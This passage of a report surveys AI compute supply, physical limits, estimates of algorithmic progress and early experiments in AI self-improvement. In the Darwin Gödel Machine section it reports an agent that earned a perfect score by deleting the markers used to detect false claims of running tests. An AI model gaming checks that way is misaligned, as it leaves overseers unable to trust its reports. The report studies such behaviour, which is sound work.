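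Money is becoming tighter too. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left over after investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Bank of America estimates that the big cloud companies could invest $1.16 trillion in 2027, leaving them with a combined negative cash flow of about $163 billion (LaC News24, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, 2026). They can borrow to cover such a gap for a while. Supply still seems to be the more immediate limit for Microsoft, which cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because other companies delivered data-centre capacity late.

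The leading developers have partly escaped these limits by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), while the world's total roughly tripled that year. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the total and kept growing a third faster than the rest of the industry, they would have about 80% within five years. Continuing to grow fourfold a year after that would require worldwide investment in AI to more than double every year. That investment is already close to 1% of the world's economic output, so after seven doublings it would exceed everything the world now produces. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be possible only if AI greatly sped up the economy itself.

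### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three ways AI could drive its own progress, two of which involve designing and making chips. In the software loop, AI takes over the research at AI companies, and the resulting software progress produces AI that is better at research. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, so that each factory makes more powerful chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories, which increases the supply of chips.

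| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | About 65% | About 6 |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | About 5 with energy captured on Earth |

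Davidson and colleagues expect the loops to start in the order listed in the table. Software work is done entirely on computers, and AI companies can easily study and record how their own staff do it. Chip research depends on physical experiments and on skills that specialists pass on to apprentices, so developers have less data with which to train an AI to do it. Chip production needs capable robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

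Factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that making enough chips to double the world's stock would take about a year. A company that needed chips for only one large training run could get them sooner.

A loop accelerates if doubling the effort that goes into it more than doubles what comes out. In the past, each doubling of all the resources spent on chip research went with about five doublings of performance per dollar. Twice as many robots can build twice as many more, and any improvement in their design adds to that. The robot loop is the slowest to start, but it is therefore also the most likely to keep accelerating. These odds leave out regulation and conflict. The chip record also includes spending on laboratories and equipment, so an AI that added only more thinking would get less than five doublings.

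All three loops together could raise effective compute by about 23 orders of magnitude. Davidson and colleagues equate a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with three orders of magnitude, including software progress. By that measure, the software loop could add four such jumps, and the two hardware loops about two each. The software estimate is probably the least reliable, because seven of its twelve orders of magnitude assume methods that learn more efficiently than the human brain.

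In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, a rapid burst of software progress fades after about three orders of magnitude, and the hardware loops then start slowly. They consider a leap to superintelligence within days very unlikely, because compute is limited and a new model takes months to train. The hardware loops could eventually become very fast, though. Fruit flies can double their numbers, and so their total brain tissue, within days, which shows that some kinds of computing machinery can be copied quickly. The comparison is limited because a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, as Davidson and colleagues admit, and because flies reproduce without the lithography machines used to make chips.

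### Putting existing chips to a new use

A company can load a finished model onto chips it already has in minutes or hours, so hardware could have a sudden effect if someone moved a large stock of it from one job to another. By May 2026, Anthropic had agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which is equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had the equivalent of at least a million H100s at the end of 2025, so this contract may have added up to 30% to its compute. Google could more than double the compute of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, by taking chips from cloud customers and from the systems that recommend videos and advertisements.

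The gain from such transfers is limited. OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, so taking over all the others would have multiplied its supply by seven to ten. Final training runs used only about a tenth of its research compute in 2024, so stopping its experiments could give a single run a similar increase, but would also end its search for better methods.

Switching a cluster from training a model to running it could have a larger effect. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, a third of what training takes. The following example starts with a cluster that can do a training run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days:

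1. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so a cluster that delivers 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time runs at about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second.
2. Suppose the model has 200 billion active parameters, meaning the weights that it uses for any one token. Many current models use only some of their weights at a time. Each token then takes 2 × 200 billion = 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 145 million tokens a second.
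4. If each AI worker produces 10 tokens a second, the cluster can run some 14 million of them.

At ten tokens a second, or about seven English words, each AI worker would write roughly three times as fast as most people talk, day and night. The cluster would need about 145,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed, or about a tenth of Colossus 2. For comparison, a leading AI company employs only a few thousand people.

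Real clusters fall well short of this when they serve a model. In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens at once, because the whole text is already available. When a model writes, it has to finish each token before starting the next, and the chips must fetch the weights from memory again for every token. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. If a weight is one byte and each token needs two operations with it, about 150 workers have to share every fetch to keep the chip busy. Each worker also needs memory for the text it has read and written so far, so fewer fit when tasks are long. The problem is worse for models that use only some of their weights for each token, because all the weights still take up memory and different workers need different ones.

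If these losses cut output by nine tenths, 1.4 million workers would remain. That is close to the starting point of Greenblatt's estimate, a workforce equivalent to a million people. Ten tokens a second may also be too slow for hard problems. A reasoning model that writes 36,000 tokens before it answers would take an hour at that speed, and running each worker faster would leave fewer workers.

Millions of copies of a model are also no more intelligent than one. They can make up for this on problems where a lucky attempt is enough. If each copy has a probability p of solving a problem, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n copies succeeds is

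**P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each copy of a model had an independent one-in-a-million chance of finding a mathematical proof, 14 million copies would almost certainly find one, and a program could check which had succeeded. But copies with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not really independent. If the necessary idea is beyond the model, each copy's chance is practically zero and adding more copies doesn't help. Many research ideas also can't be checked without an expensive experiment, so somebody would have to pick the best of 14 million proposals. A better model might need only a few attempts.

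A large group of people can still lose to one more capable person. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. AI copies could combine their ideas better than a vote does, but research can only be divided up so far. Switching a computing cluster to running AI copies could give a company a million extra researchers within a day, but each would only be as good as the model the company already had.

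### Physical limits

Limits on factories and money will slow the growth of hardware long before physics does. The most important physical limit for chips is the Landauer limit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each bit erased. Colossus 2 has about 630 watts of power per H100-equivalent, or about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation at full speed, which is some 200 million times the limit for one bit. But a single multiplication erases many bits. If it erases a few hundred, chips could become about a million times more efficient, which agrees with the six orders of magnitude that Davidson and colleagues allow for chip technology.

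They expect current chipmaking methods to deliver only about two of those six orders of magnitude. Performance per dollar has been growing by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, and at that pace two orders would take about 12 years and six about 35. Energy efficiency may improve at a different rate from cost, so these times are only a rough guide. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in theory get below the Landauer limit, but nobody has yet built a competitive reversible processor.

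The number of AI chips could grow by five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold. At roughly a kilowatt each, the 20 million H100 equivalents of late 2025 would use 20 gigawatts. 100,000 times as many would use 2,000 terawatts, about a hundred times humanity's total energy use today. Solar panels that turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would have to cover more than a third of the Earth's land to supply that much power. If it came from nuclear reactors instead, the waste heat would warm the planet about as strongly as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Davidson and colleagues estimate that expanding into space could add another nine orders of magnitude, but only for a civilisation that captures all the sun's energy.

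## How fast do better algorithms and data replace compute?

A developer that cannot get more chips can still try to do more with the ones it has. In 2020 the computer scientists Fichte, Hecher and Szeider compared the gains from better software and better hardware for SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to make a long logical formula true. They ran solvers from 2019 on computers from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues recount in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, which means that two decades of better software had helped SAT solving about as much as two decades of better hardware.

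For AI, researchers have mostly estimated the value of software from models that companies had already trained. These estimates require knowing each model's release date, training compute and capability. Companies often keep the amount of compute secret, and few benchmarks stay useful long enough to compare old models with new ones.

### Two ways to measure software progress

The simpler method starts from a fixed level of capability. Researchers find the models that reach it and follow how the training compute falls over time:

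**yearly gain = (compute of older model ÷ compute of newer model)^(1 / years between them)**

AlexNet was the leading image-recognition network of 2012. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 developers could match its performance with 1/44 of the compute, so efficiency grew by an average factor of 1.7 a year.

The answer depends heavily on the performance level researchers choose. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) measured how quickly the compute needed for image recognition halved. It took 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, a gain of about 3 times a year, but only 0.67 months at 88% accuracy, which would be a gain of about 250,000 times a year. Few models reach the highest levels, so two released close together can produce an absurd result. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the training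 compute. Epoch AI points out that this pair alone would imply a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million, times a year.

The other method fits a statistical model to many AI systems at once. Ho and colleagues used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started with the Chinchilla formula, in which the error depends on the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D, and let both count for more as time passed:

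**effective weights = N × e^(u·t)**

**effective data = D × e^(v·t)**

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and u and v are the rates at which software makes weights and data more useful. Compute is proportional to N × D, so software multiplies effective compute by e^(u + v) every year. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given error halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is equivalent to multiplying effective compute by almost 3 each year.

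*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses benchmark scores instead of prediction errors, and a shorter formula:

**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta used the same methods and data throughout each family. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so software cut the compute needed by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, every year. The result is very sensitive to k. Using only the Llama family gives a factor of 5 a year, while Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20.

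Epoch AI has collected two further estimates. Aaron Scher tracked the compute needed to reach fixed levels of capability, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker fitted a statistical model. Anson Ho, lead author of both studies described above, gave his own judgement in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) | Statistical model, pre-training only |
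| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) | Statistical model, mostly pre-training |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | 6× | 1× to 50× (95%, across model families) | Statistical model, mostly pre-training |
| Scher (2025) | 16× (median), 20× (best guess) | 2× to 200× (80%, for the best guess) | Fixed capability, mostly pre-training |
| Anson Ho (2026) | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) | Judgement, including post-training |

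The interval for Ho and colleagues comes from a later calculation with updated data and is much wider than the one they first published. Training compute has been growing by a factor of about 5 a year, which falls between the software gains of 3 and 10 times a year, so we can't tell from these estimates whether software or hardware has been adding more.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary text, and their data end in 2023. The higher estimates use benchmarks and more recent models. Companies work hard to do well on benchmarks, and if they train a model on material that resembles the test questions, its score can improve faster than its general ability. Ho thinks this should reduce the estimates only slightly, because models apply some of what they learn to other tasks.

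The statistical models also assume that every developer has equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill showed that this could badly distort the result, since the companies with the most compute may also have the best methods. According to Epoch AI, the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of what Ho and colleagues estimated.

The most serious omission is post-training. Companies publish too little about the compute they use for it for anyone to work out a reliable trend. Rough calculations suggest that a single post-training technique usually improves performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Ho and Arden Berg estimated that the first reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to about 10 times as much training compute on science and mathematics benchmarks, which Epoch AI compares to the arrival of the transformer. At 3 times a year,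 that is about two years of progress. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which a measure based only on training compute leaves out.

Ho tries to include all of this in his figure of 10 times a year, which he says might change from one day to the next. At least one simple comparison supports a gain of several times a year. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with about as much compute as GPT-3, and it does far better on the MMLU exam. From this pair, Epoch AI calculates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

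### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

Ho and colleagues also concluded that compute contributed more than software to the improvement between 2012 and 2023. They estimate that raw compute grew by seven orders of magnitude, while algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient, or 4.3 orders of magnitude. Software therefore provided a little under two fifths of the growth in effective compute.

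More recent estimates of software's share are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the best models have improved by 0.55 units a year on its scale, and that software alone would have added about 0.3 units a year if compute had stayed fixed. The software estimate is so uncertain that the share could be anywhere from a fifth to nine tenths.

Both calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tests this assumption by comparing the transformer with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read.

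First, they took a small modern transformer, replaced one feature at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most features each cut compute by less than half. Their gains also overlapped, so multiplying them overestimated the total. The product implied that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure at this small size was 7.9.

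They then trained both designs at many sizes. In the first version of the study, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A revised version gives similar gains of 7.9 and 29 times at two levels of error. By contrast, a transformer with several features from 2017 improved with size almost as fast as a modern one, so the modern design's advantage hardly grew.

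The fitted curves show why the gap between the two designs widens. In the revised version, the part of the error above the floor falls in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is training compute. If C is the compute used for the transformer, the number of times as much that an LSTM would need grows like this:

**gain ∝ C^(0.093 / 0.067 − 1) = C^0.39**

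Each tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the transformer's advantage about 2.4 times as large, although the transformer itself has not changed.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the size of real training runs. In the first version, all the innovations together were worth more than 20,000 times at 10²³ FLOP. The revised version stops at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its estimate for a notable model of 2023, and gives 3,360 times. That total comes from three gains multiplied together:

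- 352 times from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer,
- 3.7 times from balancing model size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues advised,
- 2.6 times from everything else in the study.

The first two gains both grow with scale and make up 88% of the total, measured in orders of magnitude. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the innovations together might improve efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would bring in a decade.

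If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of new ideas came from two old ones that became more valuable as training runs grew. Steven Byrnes illustrates this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) by imagining that developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their training runs. The usual method would still have found software progress every year, because the transformer's lead over the LSTM kept growing. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a single series of ever larger models would show 63% progress a year when measured against LSTMs and none against ordinary transformers.

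However, the experiments were tiny. They covered roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs. The final experiments took eight Nvidia V100 chips three days. The first version's projection to 10²³ FLOP therefore extends the results by at least five orders of magnitude, and a modest error in the slopes would greatly change it. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, their total of 3,360 ranged from 485 to 35,860.

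The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years finding the best way to scale up transformers and hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs. Better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The exact totals are therefore very uncertain, but the claim that two innovations account for most of the measured gain is more reliable, since it held under every change of slope the team tried.

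Some later work suggests that the study understates how much depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, are twice as efficient as ordinary ones at every size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one paper that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold one at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both papers the gain grows with compute.

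### Better data and distillation

OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If software became 10 times more efficient each year, it would have become about a million times more efficient between the two releases, yet both models are transformers with fairly similar designs. Another explanation for the fast estimates is that developers have learned to prepare much better training data.

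The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. His best example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same design and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Qwen3's training data included vast amounts of artificial text, such as mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, chosen to teach the skills that benchmarks test. Millidge also points to Microsoft's Phi models, which became much more capable without a matching increase in size or compute. AI companies evidently value good data, since two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

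Millidge says he is relying on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence. Gains from data may also be narrower than they look. He suspects that Llama 2 knows more than Qwen3 about obscure internet forums from 2008, but nobody tests for that. Some of the measured progress therefore comes from teaching models what people want to measure, which is still useful when the tests cover skills that people need.

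He proposed a direct experiment, training old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute. Patel and Han did almost exactly this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They combined public training recipes with public text collections from 2019 to 2025, trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to using only 3.7 times as much.

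Multiplying these gains would give a total of 44 times. But when Patel and Han changed both the data and the recipe, they measured a gain of about 15 times over six years, or 1.57 times a year. Estimates that multiply the benefits of separate improvements may therefore be much too high, as they were in Gundlach's experiments. Patel and Han's yearly gain is well below the 3 times that Ho and colleagues found, partly because such small runs miss any gain that appears only at larger scales.

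The balance between data and design may be different in the largest models. A small model can learn only so much, so it benefits from carefully filtered data. A large model can learn almost everything in a collection, and filtering may leave it with too little training data. Forethought cites research in which filtering helped less as compute increased, until it was best not to filter at all. Patel and Han add that many design improvements mainly allow developers to train huge models without training breaking down, a benefit that hardly shows up in a small run. Most of their text collections were also selected from the same archive of web pages, and developers can't keep improving the selection forever.

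A well-known attempt to reproduce GPT-2 cheaply gives a similar result. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote a program called nanochat that trains a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73. Training the original seven years earlier cost about $43,000, or 600 times as much. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that better data might explain a factor of 8, cheaper hardware 6, better learning algorithms 5, and code better suited to the chips 2.5. He chose these numbers to fit the total and says he is no expert, so they show only that such a split is plausible. Excluding his factor for hardware leaves a 100-fold drop in cost, or 1.9-fold a year.

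Some artificial data comes from another AI. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate the answers of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer weights. Epoch AI reports that training it took about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher.

However, the saving depends on not counting the teacher's own training. The large model has to be trained first, so distillation spreads a capability to cheaper models more easily than it creates a new one. It probably doesn't explain most of the measured software progress either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a gain of 6 times a year when it excluded models known to be distilled, and 5 times a year when it included them. But companies often don't disclose distillation, so some of the remaining models may also have been distilled.

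### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI tried to make progress through a larger pre-training run with GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI news site Transformer, reports that many people found the model disappointing. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 followed six months later and did better with less training compute because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

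On the scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The difference of 0.56 is about as much as the best models normally gain in a year. The study's value for k also gives a rough idea of how much extra compute would have closed the gap without any change of method:

**extra compute = e^(0.56 / 0.168) ≈ 28 times**

The k values of the separate Llama families give answers from 16 to just over 100 times. The calculation extrapolates from Meta's models to OpenAI's, but the saving in training compute was probably large.

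A longer series of models may show the same thing. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, about 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. In that time, scores on the Rosetta Stone scale rose from 1.77 for GPT-4o to 2.28 for o1, 2.51 for o3 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

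GPT-5 therefore improved on earlier models without a larger final training run, but OpenAI probably still used more compute in total, counting experiments. It had found a better use for its compute, and such opportunities are temporary. Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably need more training compute again.

The new method also depended on earlier growth in scale. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. Forethought thinks reasoning training probably works very badly on models below a certain size, although nobody has measured exactly how its benefits grow with scale. With a model as weak as GPT-2, it might have been a waste of time. If so, the software that made GPT-5 so efficient would have had little value without the hardware used to train its predecessors.

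### When hardware and algorithms are real alternatives

Effective compute is usually calculated by multiplying hardware by software efficiency, so a tenfold gain in either counts the same. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that this formula is wrong for AI, because past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones. It considers an extreme alternative in which capability is limited by either algorithms or training compute, whichever is in shorter supply, so a better algorithm may not help until training compute increases.

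The evidence falls between the two formulas. The transformer was already several times better than the LSTM in very small experiments, so it was useful without a huge training run, but most of its present advantage depends on one. Using the first version of Gundlach's figures, Forethought estimates that software efficiency rose 21,400-fold as compute grew, but would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. In that case, it would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of that slower progress would still have come from the switch to transformers.

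Doubling every 13 months is a gain of 1.9 times a year, which is close to Byrnes's figure for nanochat excluding hardware gains and not far above the 1.57 times that Patel and Han measured. All three figures are rough, and none includes the recent gains from reasoning models. But they suggest that pre-training software improves by somewhat less than a factor of 2 a year at a small, fixed scale, while estimates for frontier models, which keep growing, are usually between 3 and 20.

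It can be hard to tell whether a gain comes from hardware or software. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that better algorithms and more efficient use of hardware together gave a roughly 4-fold improvement a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suspects that such figures count some gains twice. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their top speed. It buys many more, and the difficulty of connecting them lowers this to 40% until its engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers may call this a 1.5-fold improvement in software, but anyone who has already counted all the new chips as working at 60% would count the gain twice by adding it.

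Past progress can't be neatly divided into shares from algorithms and compute, a little like the way a rectangle's area can't be divided into shares from its width and height. In the future, though, algorithms could still improve without growth in compute. If the supply of chips stopped growing, developers would lose the automatic gains from training old designs at larger sizes, and would have to find new ideas or better data. This matters for the prospect of runaway progress in software alone, because past trends include gains that fixed hardware would not provide.

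However, developers would keep the chips they already had, and a new method whose gains grow with scale would benefit from all of them at once. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm that would cut the compute needed by two thirds if found today, but might cut it by a factor of 100 if found later, when training runs were much larger. A sudden jump from a single idea is therefore more plausible after a long build-up of hardware than before it.

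## Can AI systems already improve themselves, and at what cost?

Researchers discussed self-improving programs long before neural networks became the leading approach to AI. In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky used the term "seed AI" for a program built to understand and rewrite its own source code, so that each version would be better at rewriting than the last. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a strict version called the Gödel machine, which could change any part of its own code, but only after proving mathematically that the change would help. Nobody has built a useful one, because such proofs are too difficult for most real programs.

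A seed AI's abilities lie in its code, whereas a neural network's lie mostly in its weights. The program that runs a transformer can fit into a few hundred lines, which mainly specify what the chips multiply. Rewriting that program could make the model faster or cheaper to run, but its answers would stay much the same. The closest thing to a seed AI's source code is the code and data that developers use in training. An AI that edits those changes only the next model, because its own training is already over.

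AI systems can already make both kinds of change, but the costs range from almost nothing to hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Tools, settings and weights

A model's written instructions and scaffolding are the cheapest parts of an AI system to change. An AI can write a new version of either in minutes and use it immediately, so nearly all the cost comes from testing whether it is better.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replacing Schmidhuber's proofs with trial and error. They started with a simple coding agent, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, their system picked an agent from its archive, showed it a record of its failures and had it rewrite its own tools and working routine. The new agent then attempted some programming problems and joined the archive if it still worked.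 After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports, up from 20% at the start. On another programming test, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The agents made improvements that a sensible engineer might make, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it and trying several solutions before choosing one. The new tools also helped when the team swapped in a different model. A full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, mostly for inference compute. Claude's weights never changed, so the agent's ideas for further improvements still came from the same model. A comparison version, in which the agent that made the changes stayed fixed, also improved, though by less, so self-improvement explains only part of the gain.

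The experiment also showed how such a search can go wrong. The team wanted agents to stop claiming they had run tests when they had not, but one agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers the team used to detect false claims.

An AI could also raise its own reasoning effort. This would take effect immediately but make every later answer more expensive, as higher effort did for o3 on ARC Prize's puzzles.

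Fine-tuning goes further and changes the weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model with 7 billion weights read short passages, write study notes and train on those notes. The model then answered questions about the passages without seeing them again. It got 33.5% right after training on the passages alone. After reinforcement learning had taught it to write useful notes, training on both the passages and its notes raised the score to 47%. Notes written by the much larger GPT-4.1 were slightly less effective.

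Testing each set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds because the researchers had to fine-tune the model and then evaluate it. Although that is fast for a change to the weights, it is slow for a method that needs thousands of attempts. The model also tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones. It had learned facts more efficiently, which is useful but different from becoming better at AI research.

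### Training code and new designs

AI systems have also improved the code that trains other models. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of the same name, has Gemini models propose changes to a program. It runs each new version, scores it automatically and builds on the best ones. AlphaEvolve sped up one of the routines used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the routine had taken up only about 5% of the training time.

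AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this is a real but small case of an AI speeding up the training of its successor. If software progress makes training three times as efficient every year, a 1% saving equals about three days of progress. Novikov and colleagues themselves called the gains moderate and said each turn of the feedback loop takes months.

Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, lets an AI agent work unsupervised on a short training program. The agent edits the program, trains a small model for five minutes on a single chip, and keeps the edit if the model's error falls. Karpathy also let an agent work for about two days on nanochat, his cheap reproduction of GPT-2. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Those changes also improved a model with twice as many layers, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a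 saving of 11%.

Excluding savings from cheaper hardware, the cost of matching GPT-2 had been falling about 1.9-fold a year, so the agent made about two months of ordinary progress in two days. Karpathy had already tuned nanochat by hand, which makes the result more impressive. But about 97% of the changes failed, and so many failures were practical only because the model was tiny. The improved model was also far too weak to take over the research from the large commercial model that had improved it, so the gains did not make the agent better at the next round of research.

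The most dramatic figures come from a test that Anthropic runs whenever it releases a model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

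Anthropic warns that this is not a speed-up of real training, because the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Google's engineers had already optimised the code that AlphaEvolve worked on, which helps explain why the saving there was 1%. The rise from 3 to 52 is better evidence that Claude has become much more skilled at this kind of work and now far exceeds what a person can do in a day.

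A new network design is the most expensive change, because weights learned under one design rarely work in another, so the model usually has to be trained from scratch. Repeating Grok 4's training run on H100s would take about 350 million chip-hours, or $700 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The Darwin Gödel Machine's two-week search cost about a thirty-thousandth as much. An AI could test designs on small models and pay for a full training run only when one looked promising, but small tests can miss innovations whose benefits depend on scale.

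| What changes | Time and compute | Gain observed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tools | Two weeks and about $22,000 for 80 rounds | SWE-bench score up from 20% to 50% |
| Inference settings | No delay, but more compute for every answer | Puzzle score up from 75.7% to 87.5% |
| Fine-tuned weights | Under a minute to test each change to a small model | Correct answers up from 33.5% to 47% |
| Training code | Two days for about 700 changes, tested on a small model | 11% less training time |
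| New design | Weeks or months, and hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model | Transformer 6 to 8 times as efficient as the LSTM in small experiments |

The gains were measured on different tests, so they can't be ranked. In the long run, training new models has raised scores on SWE-bench more than the self-edited tools did. According to Anthropic, models went from solving a few per cent of SWE-bench problems to nearly all of them in two years.

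### From one task to a whole research project

People chose the goal and wrote the test in all of these experiments, and doing so is much of the difficulty of research. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a project that gave AI agents more freedom. The agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. On the project's scale, 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers.

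Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, or $22 an hour. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. However, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher had chosen poorly, and in 127 other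 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Claude's judgement seems to be improving, but the test does not show that it matches a good researcher's.

The speed of research as a whole depends on how much of the work AI can do faster. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then

**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p / s)**

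This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first used to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. Suppose coding makes up 30% of the work at an AI company. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, research goes 1.37 times as fast. If coding becomes instant, research still goes only 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as fast, because the other 70% of the work takes as long as before. Anthropic has already met this problem, finding that people could not review code quickly enough once Claude was writing most of it.

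Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports an Anthropic study which found that AI agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, so some of the time that AI saves goes into managing it.

### What faster coding shows

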